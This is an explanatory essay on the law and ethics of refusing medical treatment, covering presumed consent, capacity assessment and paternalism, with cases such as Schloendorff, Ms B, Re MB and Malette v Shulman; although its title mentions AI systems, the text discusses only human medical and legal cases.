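# Refusing rescue and being helped without asking: competent refusal, presumed consent and AI systems

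## Refusal, silence and consent: the basic ideas

An adult who understands what is at stake may refuse medical treatment, even if they will die without it, and a doctor who treats them anyway may have to pay damages. When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, doctors assume that the patient would want to live and start treatment without asking. Both rules depend on consent, which is a person's permission for someone else to do something to them that would otherwise wrong them. Lawyers and philosophers have worked out most of these ideas in medicine, where helping often means cutting and injecting. Outside medicine too, anyone who steps in to help another person faces the questions of whether a refusal binds them and what they may do if they get no answer.

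### Mrs Schloendorff's operation

American lawyers usually start with a sentence from the 1914 judgment in Mary Schloendorff's case. In 1908 she had gone into the New York Hospital, a charity, with a stomach disorder. After some weeks the house physician, Dr Bartlett, found a lump, and a visiting surgeon, Dr Stimson, advised an operation. The doctors told her that they could not identify the lump without examining her under ether. She agreed to the examination and, by her account, told Bartlett that there must be no operation. At midnight, while a nurse was preparing her, she repeatedly asked the nurse whether she understood this. The nurse said that she did, and that the preparation was the same for an examination as for an operation. Mrs Schloendorff also told the doctor who gave her the gas. The next day, while she was unconscious, surgeons removed a fibroid tumour. Gangrene then developed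 in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers.

Bartlett, Stimson and many of the nurses contradicted the patient's account, but the appeal judges had to take it as true because the trial judge had directed a verdict for the hospital. In *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), the New York Court of Appeals classed what she described as trespass rather than negligence, because she objected to the surgeons' operating at all, however well they did it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that anyone "of adult years and sound mind" has the right to decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits an assault and owes damages. He made an exception for "cases of emergency where the patient is unconscious" and the surgeon must operate before anyone can obtain consent.

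Mrs Schloendorff lost her suit against the hospital. The court held that a charitable hospital merely procured doctors for its patients, and that the doctors acted on their own responsibility and were answerable for any wrong. The famous sentence therefore did not decide the case. Pelfrey Duryea and Dineen (2022), in *Commentary on Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital*, call it "mere dicta", meaning remarks on which the result does not depend. (They also describe the operation as a hysterectomy, though Cardozo mentioned only a tumour.) The Court of Appeals itself had said in *Berg v. NY Soc. for Relief of Crippled* (1956) that the "true holding" of *Schloendorff* concerned the immunity of non-profit hospitals.

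The patient's refusal did affect Cardozo's reasoning, though it did not win her the case. Charitable hospitals had two defences at the time, and one was that a patient who accepts charity gives up the right to sue. Cardozo thought this defence could hardly apply to a woman who had forbidden the operation, and he rested the decision on the other one. The court abandoned the hospitals' immunity in *Bing v. Thunig* (1957), but his remark is still in use.

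Cardozo was also not the first to require consent; he cited earlier cases from Illinois and Minnesota. The LSU Law Center attributes the sentence's fame to its clarity and adds that Cardozo required only consent. The doctrine of informed consent, under which the doctor must first explain the risks and alternatives, came later. Writers on that doctrine almost always quote him, according to *Phantom Tumors and Hysterical Women* (2005), and the quotation commonly stops before the exception.

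Cardozo's exception covers unconscious patients whom nobody has had the chance to ask, not those who answered before losing consciousness. Mrs Schloendorff was unconscious when the surgeons operated, but she had refused the operation before the doctors anaesthetised her, so the exception did not apply to her.

### Four situations

Suppose a passer-by finds a woman slumped on a bench, grey in the face. She may ask for help, be awake but say nothing, be unconscious, or say she doesn't want anyone to touch her.

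If a person asks for help, most of the difficulty disappears, though a request has limits. Mrs Schloendorff sought a hospital's care and agreed to ether, but that did not mean she agreed to surgery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else doing a particular thing to them, under a particular description. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, list the conditions for valid consent. The person must have the capacity to decide, understand what they are permitting, be free of force and deceit, and give a recognisable sign of agreement. Whoever seeks the consent must disclose what they know to be relevant. The bar for understanding is low on this account. If a man with a sore neck lets a friend "crack" it, his consent is valid even though neither of them knows that the twist is dangerous. His consent would be invalid if the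 person doing it were an osteopath who knew of the danger and didn't tell him.

If she is awake and silent, the helper can ask her. Silence amounts to consent only where both sides know a convention that makes it so. DeGrazia and Millum give the example of a committee chair who asks for objections and hears none. A patient who sees the needle and holds out an arm to the nurse does something similar. Philosophers call this tacit consent, and it is real consent, expressed without words. Strangers share no convention about what silence on a park bench means, and asking takes a few seconds, so a helper who guesses instead has little excuse.

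If a patient is unconscious, nobody can ask whether she wants treatment, and waiting may kill her. The helper therefore needs a presumption, an assumption to act on unless evidence contradicts it. The law supplies one in the emergency exception, which allows urgent treatment without consent when the patient cannot decide. People often explain this exception by presumed consent, which treats a silent person as willing because she would probably agree if she could answer.

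Critics call presumed consent a fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent responds by distinguishing two readings. On the first, the woman has presumably already consented. The critics are right to reject this reading, since failing to carry a card that forbids treatment is not agreeing to it. On the second, she presumably would have consented had she been able to decide, because most people would and nothing suggests that she is different. This is hypothetical consent, a prediction about her that can be wrong. DeGrazia and Millum argue that even a highly accurate prediction is not an exercise of her right to choose, because she has not chosen anything.

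If a person refuses help, the helper shouldn't presume consent, because she has said what she wants. The helper has to check instead that she has decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a choice. The helper also has to check that she knows what she is refusing and that nobody is coercing her. Doctors judge capacity for one decision at one time, so a patient may be able to choose her clothes for the day but unable to decide about her retirement. The choice need not be sensible. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal held that a competent adult may generally refuse treatment even at the risk of death, and even if doctors and the wider community think the decision is mistaken.

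A refusal that passes the test is a competent refusal, and treating the woman in spite of it is battery: the civil wrong of touching someone intentionally without their consent or another legal justification, even if the touching does them good. (Cardozo wrote "assault", but lawyers now generally use "battery" for the unwanted touching itself.)

DeGrazia and Millum call the right to refuse the mirror of the requirement to obtain consent, but the two may not match exactly. The encyclopedia's entry on consent describes a patient with capacity who refuses safe and urgent surgery because of a simple misunderstanding of the medical facts, when there is no time to correct it. Equally uninformed consent might well have been invalid, yet medical practice still forbids restraining her and operating. Some philosophers think that practice is mistaken and would allow the operation. Others conclude that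 refusing an intrusion into the body has to meet a lower standard than consenting to one.

People can also refuse help before an emergency by recording an advance refusal, which applies when they cannot speak. If the woman on the bench is carrying one, the helper is again dealing with a refusal, but must assess it without being able to question her. Not every earlier remark has this force. DeGrazia and Millum hold that someone who once said "I would never want to be kept on a machine like that" has expressed a preference but has not exercised a right. They add that most adults in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have never filled in an advance directive, the document in which people usually record such decisions. A doctor will therefore probably not find one for most unconscious patients.

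### The unsafe bridge

Testing a refusal takes time, and meanwhile somebody may have to hold the person back. Philosophers usually discuss whether this restraint itself wrongs the person by using an example from chapter 5 of Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man starts across a bridge that an onlooker knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill wrote that the onlooker may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

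Mill kept this permission narrow. He held that when harm is possible but not certain, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. In that case, Mill thought, others should warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think clearly.

Suppose a man is about to cross a river on a bridge that he doesn't know will collapse. A stranger who grabs his coat to stop him isn't overruling a decision to cross despite the danger, because the man hasn't made that decision. Once he has been warned, he can make it, and if he chooses to cross, a stranger who keeps holding him is overruling his choice.

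In philosophy, paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their consent. Soft paternalism is interfering with a choice only because it may be uninformed, incompetent or involuntary. Hard paternalism is overriding an informed, competent and voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* retells Mill's bridge story with a man who speaks only Japanese and cannot understand the onlooker's warning. A soft paternalist would hold him until it was clear whether he knew about the bridge, then let him go, even if he meant to kill himself. A hard paternalist might keep holding him. The retelling adds the possibility of suicide to Mill's passage, which considers only a man who does not want to fall and a man willing to risk it.

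Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, uses "soft paternalism" for a doctrine about when interference can be justified, while DeGrazia and Millum use it for the act of interfering with someone who is not competent. All of them distinguish a person who is really choosing from one who is not.

DeGrazia and Millum apply Mill's point to medicine. In their example, a middle-aged man asks his dentist to take out his wisdom teeth without an anaesthetic. He may not know what an extraction involves, he may be unable to think the matter through, or he may place a very high value on genuine experience. In their view, the dentist is entitled to delay the operation while she finds out. They draw on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who argues that paternalism is wrong because it fails to respect someone's ability to judge or act, or their authority over their own life. They argue that a dentist cannot fail in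 that way until she has good reason to think that the request is autonomous. The worse the likely consequences, the more reason she has to check. But once clinicians are confident that an informed and competent adult has decided voluntarily, overruling the decision is objectionable paternalism.

A harder case is the man who hears the warning and does not believe it. DeGrazia and Millum compare him to Ms G, a 56-year-old patient with diabetes and kidney failure whose husband left her around the time of her second leg amputation. She refused dialysis, certain that nobody would ever love her again, although she had been just as depressed after the first amputation and had recovered to lead a fulfilling life. They think her doctors should keep trying to persuade her and ask several other people to try. If her belief is plainly unwarranted and persuasion fails, they admit they have no ready answer.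 Someone who is badly wrong about the facts cannot make decisions that reflect her own values. But a rule that discounted every decision based on a false belief might discount the decisions of everyone who has retirement savings in the stock market.

### Two errors

A helper who acts on a presumption, or on a refusal they had no time to test properly, may rescue someone who had validly refused or abandon someone who wanted help.

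The case of Dax Cowart, which DeGrazia and Millum recount, suggests that wrongful rescue is not a less serious mistake just because the person is alive and may come to be glad of it. In 1973 a propane explosion left Cowart blind, without the use of his hands, and with severe burns over two-thirds of his body. He repeatedly refused treatment and asked the doctors to let him die. A psychiatrist judged him competent, but the doctors treated him anyway, and the treatments were extremely painful. Many years later Cowart no longer wanted to die, but he still maintained that they should have let him. Overriding refusals also does a more general harm. If doctors could override a refusal whenever they felt sure of doing good, refusals would protect only the patients who agreed with their doctors.

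Abandonment ends in the death of someone who would have accepted help, and who can no longer receive an apology or damages. Even a conscientious helper can abandon someone out of respect for their wishes, by mistaking an offhand remark or words spoken in delirium for a refusal.

Requiring stronger proof of a refusal tends to reduce the number of people doctors abandon but increase the number they treat against their will. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence of an incapacitated patient's wishes before anyone ended life-sustaining treatment. The court reasoned that a standard of proof is partly a judgment about how to distribute the risk of error, and that Missouri could place more of that risk on those seeking to end treatment. It observed that a mistaken decision to continue treatment may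 later be corrected, while a mistaken decision to withdraw it cannot.

This reasoning is strongest when treatment is already under way and the choice is whether to continue or stop. It is weaker for a single completed act, because nobody could later undo what Cowart's doctors had done to him. It also assumes doubt about what the patient wants, and there is no such doubt when a competent patient clearly refuses.

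## Ms B: a conscious patient refuses life support

For more than seven months, Ms B's doctors accepted that she had the capacity to refuse the ventilator that kept her alive, but they left it running. She took the National Health Service (NHS) trust that ran the hospital to court. In March 2002 the High Court in London ruled that the trust had been treating her unlawfully.

The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, set out the history in *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002). Ms B, whose real name a court order protects, was 43 and had been a senior social worker. In 1999 malformed blood vessels bled into the spinal cord in her neck. Before she recovered and went back to work, she signed a living will that asked doctors to withdraw treatment in certain conditions if she could no longer give instructions. A second bleed in February 2001 paralysed her from the neck down, and within days she needed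 a ventilator to breathe. She told her doctors about the living will, but they said its terms were not specific enough to let them withdraw treatment. After surgery in March, she could move her head a little and form words again. She then asked the doctors to switch the ventilator off.

In April two psychiatrists at the hospital found that she had capacity. The staff agreed to give her three days to say goodbye to her family and friends, but then one of the psychiatrists changed her report. The other did the same, and the hospital called off the preparations. Ms B later told the court that she had felt some relief at not having to face the goodbyes, but had never changed her mind. In August an independent psychiatrist judged her competent and not depressed. From then on the hospital treated her as able to decide, but its doctors would not switch off her life support.

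One anaesthetist testified that she had spent her professional life trying to preserve life and felt she was being asked to kill Ms B. As a compromise, the doctors offered "one-way weaning". They would reduce the number of breaths from the ventilator over about three weeks and not raise it again if she failed to cope. Her chance of ever breathing unaided was below 1%, so she would almost certainly still have died, but more slowly and perhaps in pain. Ms B refused. She also turned down spinal rehabilitation, because it would teach her to live with her disability and she wanted to recover from it.

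Butler-Sloss heard Ms B's evidence in a side ward of the intensive care unit. She found that Ms B had been competent since August and that the trust, which had delayed resolving the matter, had committed a trespass by continuing to ventilate her. She awarded small damages without setting the amount, which The Independent's *Miss B* gives as £100. CMF (2002), from the Christian Medical Fellowship, puts the costs at £55,000 and criticises the ruling for giving autonomy more weight relative to the sanctity of life.

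No individual doctor had to switch off the machine, but Butler-Sloss held that doctors who cannot bring themselves to carry out a competent patient's wishes have a duty to find others who will. A professor of intensive care at another hospital had already offered to admit Ms B and carry out her wishes. She moved there and died in April 2002 after the staff withdrew ventilation.

The judge ended with ten guidelines, including a warning to doctors not to confuse a patient's capacity with the nature of the patient's decision. A refusal that horrifies them may reflect "a difference in values rather than an absence of competence". The warning arose from what had gone wrong on the ward. Dr Sensky, the psychiatrist instructed by the Official Solicitor to advise the court, thought the clinicians had started from Ms B's decision, which they could not endorse, instead of her ability to make it.

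The judge examined Ms B's reasons at length. Stauch's *Comment on Re B* points out that this is hard to reconcile with earlier cases, which held that a competent patient may refuse for no reason at all. The criticism is fair, but once someone has raised a serious doubt about a patient's competence, a court can hardly avoid asking for her reasons, because listening to them is the obvious way to learn whether she can reason. A patient who exercises her right not to explain has to rely on the presumption that she is competent.

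### The capacity test

English judges had built the test out of earlier cases, above all that of a man known as C. He was 68 and had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, with paranoid schizophrenia. *The Right to Choose* (1994), a case note in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, reports that when he developed gangrene in 1993, a surgeon expected him to die very soon unless his leg was amputated below the knee, and put his chance of survival with less drastic treatment at 15% at best. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He agreed to have the dead tissue removed, and the immediate danger passed. But the hospital would not promise never to amputate, so he asked the High Court for an injunction.

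Mr Justice Thorpe adopted the three stages of decision-making that a psychiatrist had set out in evidence: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. C's illness gave him delusions of persecution, but nothing showed that he blamed his gangrene on the people treating him. Thorpe found that C had understood and retained what the doctors told him, that "in his own way he believes it", and that he had made a clear choice. He granted C an injunction that, according to The Independent's *Patient can refuse treatment* (1993), forbade amputation "now or in the future" without C's written consent. C's own psychiatrist had thought him incapable of making the decision. Thorpe discounted her view partly because nobody had told her that the risk of imminent death had fallen, and he thought her belief that C was about to die had affected her assessment of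 his capacity.

In England and Wales the Mental Capacity Act 2005 now governs the question. MacDonald (2015), in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, sets out its first three sections, which an assessor can work through in this order:

1. Assume that the person has capacity. Anyone who disputes it must prove the point on the balance of probabilities, meaning that incapacity is more likely than not.
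2. Take all practicable steps to help the person decide, for instance with simple language or pictures.
3. Ask whether, for this decision and at this time, the person can understand the relevant information, retain it (even briefly), use or weigh it, and communicate a choice by any means. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding. Inability at any one of these points is enough.
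4. If the person is unable to decide, ask whether the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary. Without that causal link there is no incapacity in law.

Nobody may infer incapacity merely from a person's diagnosis, age or appearance, or because their decision is unwise. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J* reports that MacDonald revised his summary in 2023 to take account of a Supreme Court decision.

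Thorpe treated believing the information as a separate stage, but it is not on the Act's list. The Court of Appeal had already made it part of weighing in 1997, reasoning that a phobia or compulsion may stifle a patient's belief in what doctors tell her, so that her decision is not a true one. American assessors generally look for something close to belief, the ability to appreciate one's own situation. Schwan's *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* lists this as one of their four abilities, with understanding, reasoning and communicating. It also cites a 2011 analysis in which 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity, compared with 2.8% of healthy elderly adults. The presumption of capacity is therefore wrong for many medical inpatients, though right for most.

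### Three patients

Ms B's case predated the Act, and an earlier version of the test applied, under which she had to be able to comprehend, retain and weigh the information. She could communicate with the help of a speaking valve, and the trust's witnesses mainly challenged her understanding. Mr G, a spinal surgeon, accepted that she was mentally competent but thought that nobody could make an informed choice about life on a ventilator without having tried rehabilitation and then life outside hospital, which might take two years. Butler-Sloss replied that on this view no patient in Ms B's position could ever choose whether to go into rehabilitation. People often have to make grave decisions without first experiencing the results. Ms B understood enough to decide, because she had researched her condition, could discuss it in detail with specialists, and knew what they were offering.

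Miss MB failed at the weighing stage, and only for a time. She was about 23 and late in pregnancy, and her baby was lying feet first, which put the baby at serious risk but posed little risk to her. *Re MB* (Butler-Sloss, 1997) describes how she signed consent forms for a caesarean section but could not bear needles. She then agreed to have the anaesthetic through a mask, but when she saw the mask on the operating table, she pushed it away. A psychiatrist found that she understood why she needed the operation and had no psychiatric disorder beyond the phobia. But when she panicked, he said, "her fear dominated all", and she could not weigh anything else. The High Court authorised treatment that evening, and the Court of Appeal upheld the order that night. The next day Miss MB signed another form, co-operated fully, and had a healthy boy.

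The judges were careful not to treat fear itself as incapacity. Fear of an operation can be a good reason to refuse it, and panic or irrationality may be evidence of incapacity but do not by themselves amount to it. Miss MB wanted the caesarean throughout and refused because of the needle, so her fear did not express an objection to the operation.

The patient in the King's College Hospital case, whom the court also called C, refused to continue dialysis. She was about 50, and a suicide attempt in September 2015 had damaged her liver and kidneys. Her doctors thought her kidneys would probably recover after weeks or months of dialysis. One put the chance at 85 to 95%, though he expected it to fall sharply if three months passed without full recovery. By her own account and her family's, she had lived for looks, money and company, and she did not believe she could get back what she called her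 "sparkle".

The trust conceded that C could understand, retain and communicate, so the only question was whether she could use or weigh her prognosis. Two psychiatrists thought she could not because her thinking was rigid and black-and-white, and one diagnosed a personality disorder. MacDonald found in the clinical notes that the news C received had not been consistently good. The day before one of her refusals, a doctor had told her that no one could predict how long recovery would take or how complete it would be. She had also told several people that she knew she might get better and did not want to. MacDonald reasoned that someone who considers a fact and gives it no weight has still weighed it, unlike someone who is unable to take it into account. He dismissed the trust's application but left the doctors free to keep trying to persuade her.

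It was a close decision, as MacDonald acknowledged. At the bedside, a patient who cannot weigh a consideration can look exactly like one who will not give it weight. Evidence from outside the disputed refusal helped to tell them apart. Miss MB had repeatedly asked for the operation, and C's daughters testified that her choice, however strange to others, fitted the way she had always lived. Where such evidence is missing, the burden of proof settles the matter in the patient's favour.

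A judge can easily get this wrong. *Re MB* describes a Rochdale case in which a woman in labour, who had already had one caesarean, said that she would rather die than have another. Her obstetrician thought her fully competent. The judge, who had very little time and information, reasoned that a woman in labour who could speak as if she accepted her own death was unable to weigh anything properly, in effect treating her refusal as proof that she was not competent to refuse. Butler-Sloss doubted that there was evidence for the judge's conclusion.

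### Why an unwise refusal binds

Suppose Mr G was right that Ms B would have come to value her life if she had gone into rehabilitation and then home. Why should her refusal still have bound the hospital?

Joel Feinberg, the American legal philosopher, answered that a competent adult is sovereign over her own life roughly as a state is sovereign over its territory. A country that governs itself badly is still independent, and its neighbours have no right to take over even if they would govern it better. DeGrazia and Millum quote his insistence on "a right to err, to be mistaken, to decide foolishly, to take big risks". On this view the hospital wronged Ms B whether or not her choice was good, because the decision about her body was hers. The view explains well why the English cases protect irrational refusals as well as wise ones. It also explains why the damages could be so small without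 being pointless. The £100 was for the trust's use of a power it did not have, not for any injury to her health.

However, Feinberg's argument from sovereignty cannot be used to determine who is competent to rule herself, only what doctors owe to someone who is. It would therefore leave the whole dispute about C unsettled.

A more modest argument, which goes back to Mill, is that people are usually the best judges of their own good. DeGrazia and Millum accept that autonomous people tend to be good at identifying and pursuing their own interests. Ms B knew things about herself that no specialist could know, including how she felt about depending on carers for everything. But the argument allows for exceptions, and Mr G testified that several patients who had wanted to die soon after a spinal injury were later grateful that doctors had ignored them. If such evidence were strong enough, an argument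 based on good judgment would support overriding the patient's refusal.

Sarah Conly, a philosopher who defends hard paternalism, bases her argument on failures of judgment like these. In *Against Autonomy* (2013) she argues that people predictably make mistakes about how to get what they want, and that a government may sometimes force them to do better, for example by banning cigarettes. Such force is justified only if the behaviour conflicts with the person's own long-term goals, the interference works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no gentler method would work as well. Conly does not want officials to replace people's goals with better ones, so her view is harder to dismiss than the paternalism of a doctor who assumes he knows what is best for a patient.

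Ms B's case does not clearly meet those conditions. She told the court that she wanted to recover, or at least to improve enough to have a better quality of life, and nobody could offer her that. Mr G accepted that none of the patients in his 1985 study had gone home still dependent on a ventilator, so the study could not show how she would feel if she did. A patient who adapts to paralysis may also have acquired new goals rather than discovered that she was mistaken about her old ones. Finding out how Ms B would feel would have meant up to two years of ventilation against her will, with no assurance that anyone would stop it at the end. Conly's argument would be stronger if a patient were about to die because of a mistake that an hour's treatment would reveal to her, and in that case it comes close to the soft paternalism in the example of the man on the unsafe bridge.

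Schwan thinks that appeals to autonomy mix two concerns. One is that a person's life should go in line with her deepest commitments, and the other is that she should control what is hers to control. The two usually support the same choice, but they conflict in his example of Hugo, who has recently started a low-carbohydrate diet and texts a friend to bring him a hoagie, a large sandwich, when a salad is available. The salad fits his commitments, but the choice of lunch is his. Ms B's refusal satisfied both concerns, which is one reason it is such a clear precedent. Miss MB's case is unusual because her commitment to a safe delivery supported treatment, and at the crucial moment she was unable to exercise control.

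Keown (2002), in *The case of Ms. B*, objects that the courts have made the right to refuse treatment so broad that it seems to include a right to commit suicide by doing so. English judges had already held that a patient who declines treatment does not commit suicide and a doctor who complies does not assist one. This reasoning fits Ms B, who said she wished not to stay alive in her condition, rather than to die. It fits the King's College patient less well because one of her reasons was a wish to complete her suicide attempt. Judging capacity in a suicidal crisis also raises separate difficulties.

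### Should graver decisions require more capacity?

In a 1992 case about a refused blood transfusion, the Court of Appeal held that the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity it requires. Butler-Sloss accepted this rule in both *Re MB* and Ms B's case. Its best-known philosophical defence is in *Deciding for Others* (1989), by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. They use the finding of capacity to balance respect for a patient's choice against protection of her well-being, so the more harm her choice risks, the better her decision-making has to be.

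Under the sliding scale, a patient may be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Take a mildly confused man with pneumonia. If he agrees to antibiotics, little can go wrong, so a rough understanding is enough. If he refuses them he may die, so the doctors require a better understanding. Critics such as the philosopher Mark Wicclair object that the man is considering the same facts and the same two options whichever way he answers. If he can understand and weigh them well enough to accept, they find it hard to see how he could lack the ability to refuse. They suspect that the sliding scale lets doctors overrule choices they dislike while claiming to measure a mental ability.

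The critics think that a higher risk should make the assessor check more carefully, but should not raise the level of ability the patient needs. A doctor might accept a quick "yes" at face value and spend two hours with a colleague testing a fatal "no", but the patient would need the same ability in both cases. Ms B was competent under either position, and both appeared in her case, though no one remarked on it. One psychiatrist, Dr I, wrote that the gravity of her decision called for a greater level of competence. Dr Sensky agreed that it called for the highest degree of scrutiny.

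For patients nearer the borderline, the choice between a threshold that moves with risk and extra scrutiny can determine the outcome. In *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (2023), Scott Kim and Noah Berens defend the moving threshold against the charge that it is paternalistic or incoherent, and reject extra scrutiny as a substitute. Daniel Fogal and Ben Schwan go further in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*. They would stop using a finding of capacity to settle who decides, and have clinicians directly consider the ethical concerns it stands in for. This is more candid, because if concern for a patient's welfare is going to influence the outcome, it is better for everyone to see that. But Ms B's doctors had kept the ventilator running because they were constantly thinking about her welfare, and the finding of capacity protected her by ending that discussion.

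The opening sections of the Mental Capacity Act contain no sliding scale that makes the test for capacity stricter for graver decisions, and they apply the balance of probabilities to every decision. Graver decisions may still be harder to make because they have more consequences to understand, so we might expect more patients to fail the same test. In the King's College case, MacDonald worried that one psychiatrist had set the bar too high by looking for a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position". Many people who accept treatment without being assessed would also fail that standard.

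This dispute matters for treating opioid overdoses, a common emergency. Naloxone, which blocks opioids, can revive someone within minutes, but it may wear off before the opioid does, so that breathing slows again. Doctors therefore recommend a period of observation. Patients often refuse observation and want to leave. *Revive and Refuse* (Marshall et al., 2024) reviews research on how opioid use disorder affects decisions and argues that some of these refusals are not autonomous even when the patient appears to have capacity.

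On Buchanan and Brock's view, these patients face a high threshold, because waiting a few hours does little harm and leaving may kill them. Their critics would keep the ordinary threshold and examine the patient more thoroughly, perhaps more than once. Withdrawal or craving might crowd out every other thought, as panic about the needle did for Miss MB. But a man who can describe the danger and says he feels too ill to sit in a corridor has given a reason at least as intelligible as exhaustion with dialysis. Marshall and colleagues may well be right about some patients, but a doctor would still have to find out whether this man is one of them. Under the English test, a diagnosis of addiction could not settle whether he has capacity. The duty to take all practicable steps seems more useful here, as it would mean treating the withdrawal, finding him somewhere bearable to wait, and asking again.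 If he still understands the risk and can weigh it, he may go.

### Other people's interests

None of these arguments gives a patient the right to endanger others. The New York Court of Appeals considered where that limit lies in the case of Denise Nicoleau, a 36-year-old nurse and Jehovah's Witness who bled heavily after a caesarean in December 1988. Her haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in the blood, fell to about a third of the normal level. She had said before she was admitted that she would refuse a transfusion, and she and her husband did refuse one. Without telling them, the hospital got an order from a judge at about noon, and it gave her blood at six that evening. She survived, and an appeal court set the order aside.

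The hospital then appealed. In *Fosmire v. Nicoleau* (1990), Chief Judge Sol Wachtler agreed that the right to refuse treatment is not absolute. A state may make vaccination compulsory to stop the spread of disease, and can generally be expected to step in when someone's conduct threatens to injure others. It may also order treatment for a child whose parents refuse it. But the state has much less reason to protect competent adults from themselves. Wachtler rejected the hospital's argument that the right belongs only to the dying and not to a healthy woman whom a simple transfusion would save.

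The hospital argued mainly that a child does best with two parents, and that a mother who refuses blood abandons her child as surely as one who leaves. Wachtler answered that neither the common law nor the legislature had ever made a patient's right depend on having no children, and that no law required parents to accept treatment for their children's sake. The state forbids abandonment, but not everything a parent might do that puts a family at risk. It permits divorce, and it sends parents to prison without ever having held that a prisoner's family must come first. Salyer, in *Fosmire v. Nicoleau*, summarises the holding as being that the state had shown no superior interest in preserving the patient's life or in benefiting her child.

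Wachtler relied partly on the absence of any statute, so his reasoning leaves a legislature some room to change the rule. It is also hardest to accept when a child has only one parent, and some American courts had not allowed refusal in that case. Yet a rule that parents must accept life-saving treatment would be odd. The law does not make a father give up motorcycling, and surgery intrudes on a person far more than a motorcycle ban would.

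English law takes the same position when a pregnant woman refuses treatment. The health authority in *Re MB* argued that the court should balance the interests of the fetus against the mother's, even if she was competent. Butler-Sloss held that the court had no power to do so. A competent woman may refuse a caesarean even if her child may die or be born with a serious disability, and the doctors may only try to persuade her. The Court of Appeal confirmed this a year later in *R (on the application of MS) v Collins and Another*, after doctors had delivered a woman's baby without her consent. It held that she kept her full right to refuse even though her decision might appear "morally repugnant".

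## Malette and Pindo Mulla: blood refused in writing

On 30 June 1979, Georgette Malette, aged 57, was unconscious when emergency staff in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, treated her. The car her husband was driving had collided head-on with a truck, and he had died. She had severe injuries to her head and face and was bleeding heavily. Doctors could question Ms B at length about her wishes, but the staff treating Malette had only a card from her purse.

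David Shulman, a family doctor who also worked shifts in the emergency department, thought Mrs Malette was going into shock from blood loss. He ordered intravenous fluids, the standard first step before a transfusion, which doctors give if the patient's blood pressure does not recover. At about this time a nurse found the card. It was in French and Mrs Malette had signed it, but it was undated and unwitnessed. It identified her as a Jehovah's Witness, whose denomination of Christianity reads the Bible as forbidding blood transfusion. She declared on it that she wanted no blood or blood products "under any circumstances", that she fully realised the implications, and that she had no objection to substitutes such as saline.

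Then her blood pressure dropped sharply and her breathing became more difficult. Shulman, who knew about the card, decided that she needed blood to survive and gave it to her himself. In *Malette v. Shulman*, a comment in the McGill Law Journal, Norman Siebrasse (1989) adds that the hospital's administrators had told Shulman to do it personally because they wanted no responsibility for the decision.

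About three hours later Mrs Malette's daughter, Celine Bisson, arrived with her husband and a church elder. She told Shulman that her mother would not want the blood, and she signed one document forbidding it and another releasing him from liability. He carried on giving it. He had four doubts about the card. Mrs Malette might have changed her religious beliefs since signing it, or signed it under pressure from her family or other Witnesses. She might not have known the risks of refusing blood. And she might have changed her mind if she had been awake and a doctor had told her that she was about to die and that blood could prevent it.

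Mrs Malette made a very good recovery, and the following June she sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and in good faith, and that his treatment "may well have been responsible for saving her life". He nevertheless held Shulman liable for battery and awarded her $20,000 for the mental and emotional suffering the transfusions had caused. In 1990 the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the finding of liability and the award.

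### Why the emergency exception did not apply

Shulman did not have Mrs Malette's consent, so his only defence was the emergency exception. Justice Robins, who wrote the appeal judgment, thought it more accurate to call the exception a privilege based on necessity than a case of implied consent. On either explanation, he wrote, the law assumes that the patient, as a reasonable person, would want emergency help if she could give instructions. If there had been no card, Shulman would not have been liable for giving the blood.

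Robins compared the card to a spoken refusal. If Mrs Malette had arrived awake, told Shulman that she refused blood whatever happened, and then passed out, he could have tried to dissuade her while she was conscious. But he could not have waited for her to lose consciousness and then treated her as someone who had expressed no view. In Robins's opinion, the card put Shulman in the same position, because Mrs Malette had foreseen that she might arrive unable to speak and had used the only practical way of telling the doctors what she wanted.

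The card did not make her need for blood any less urgent. But the exception also depends on assuming that the patient would agree to the treatment, and Shulman could not assume this when he knew she had refused blood.

### When a doctor may doubt a card

Robins allowed a doctor to treat a patient who carries a card as in any other emergency if there is evidence that the card does not express her true wishes. Such evidence might be a friend's report that she had left the faith, or a hospital record that she had recently accepted a transfusion. Shulman had no such evidence. In the trial judge's words, which Robins adopted, Shulman's doubt was honest but "not rationally founded on the evidence before him".

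The evidence Shulman did have supported the card. It was plainly Malette's, and nobody at the hospital questioned the signature. The instruction was clear and had no exceptions. Shulman knew what Jehovah's Witnesses believe about blood, as medical staff commonly did. Robins also treated her carrying the card as confirmation that she still meant it. This partly makes up for the missing date, since someone who has changed her mind about something so serious has good reason to throw the card away.

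I think the strictness is justified, because Shulman's questions could be asked about any card. An unconscious patient cannot confirm that she still holds her beliefs or that nobody pressured her to sign. If unanswered questions were enough to override a card, a doctor could set aside any written refusal without learning anything about the person who wrote it.

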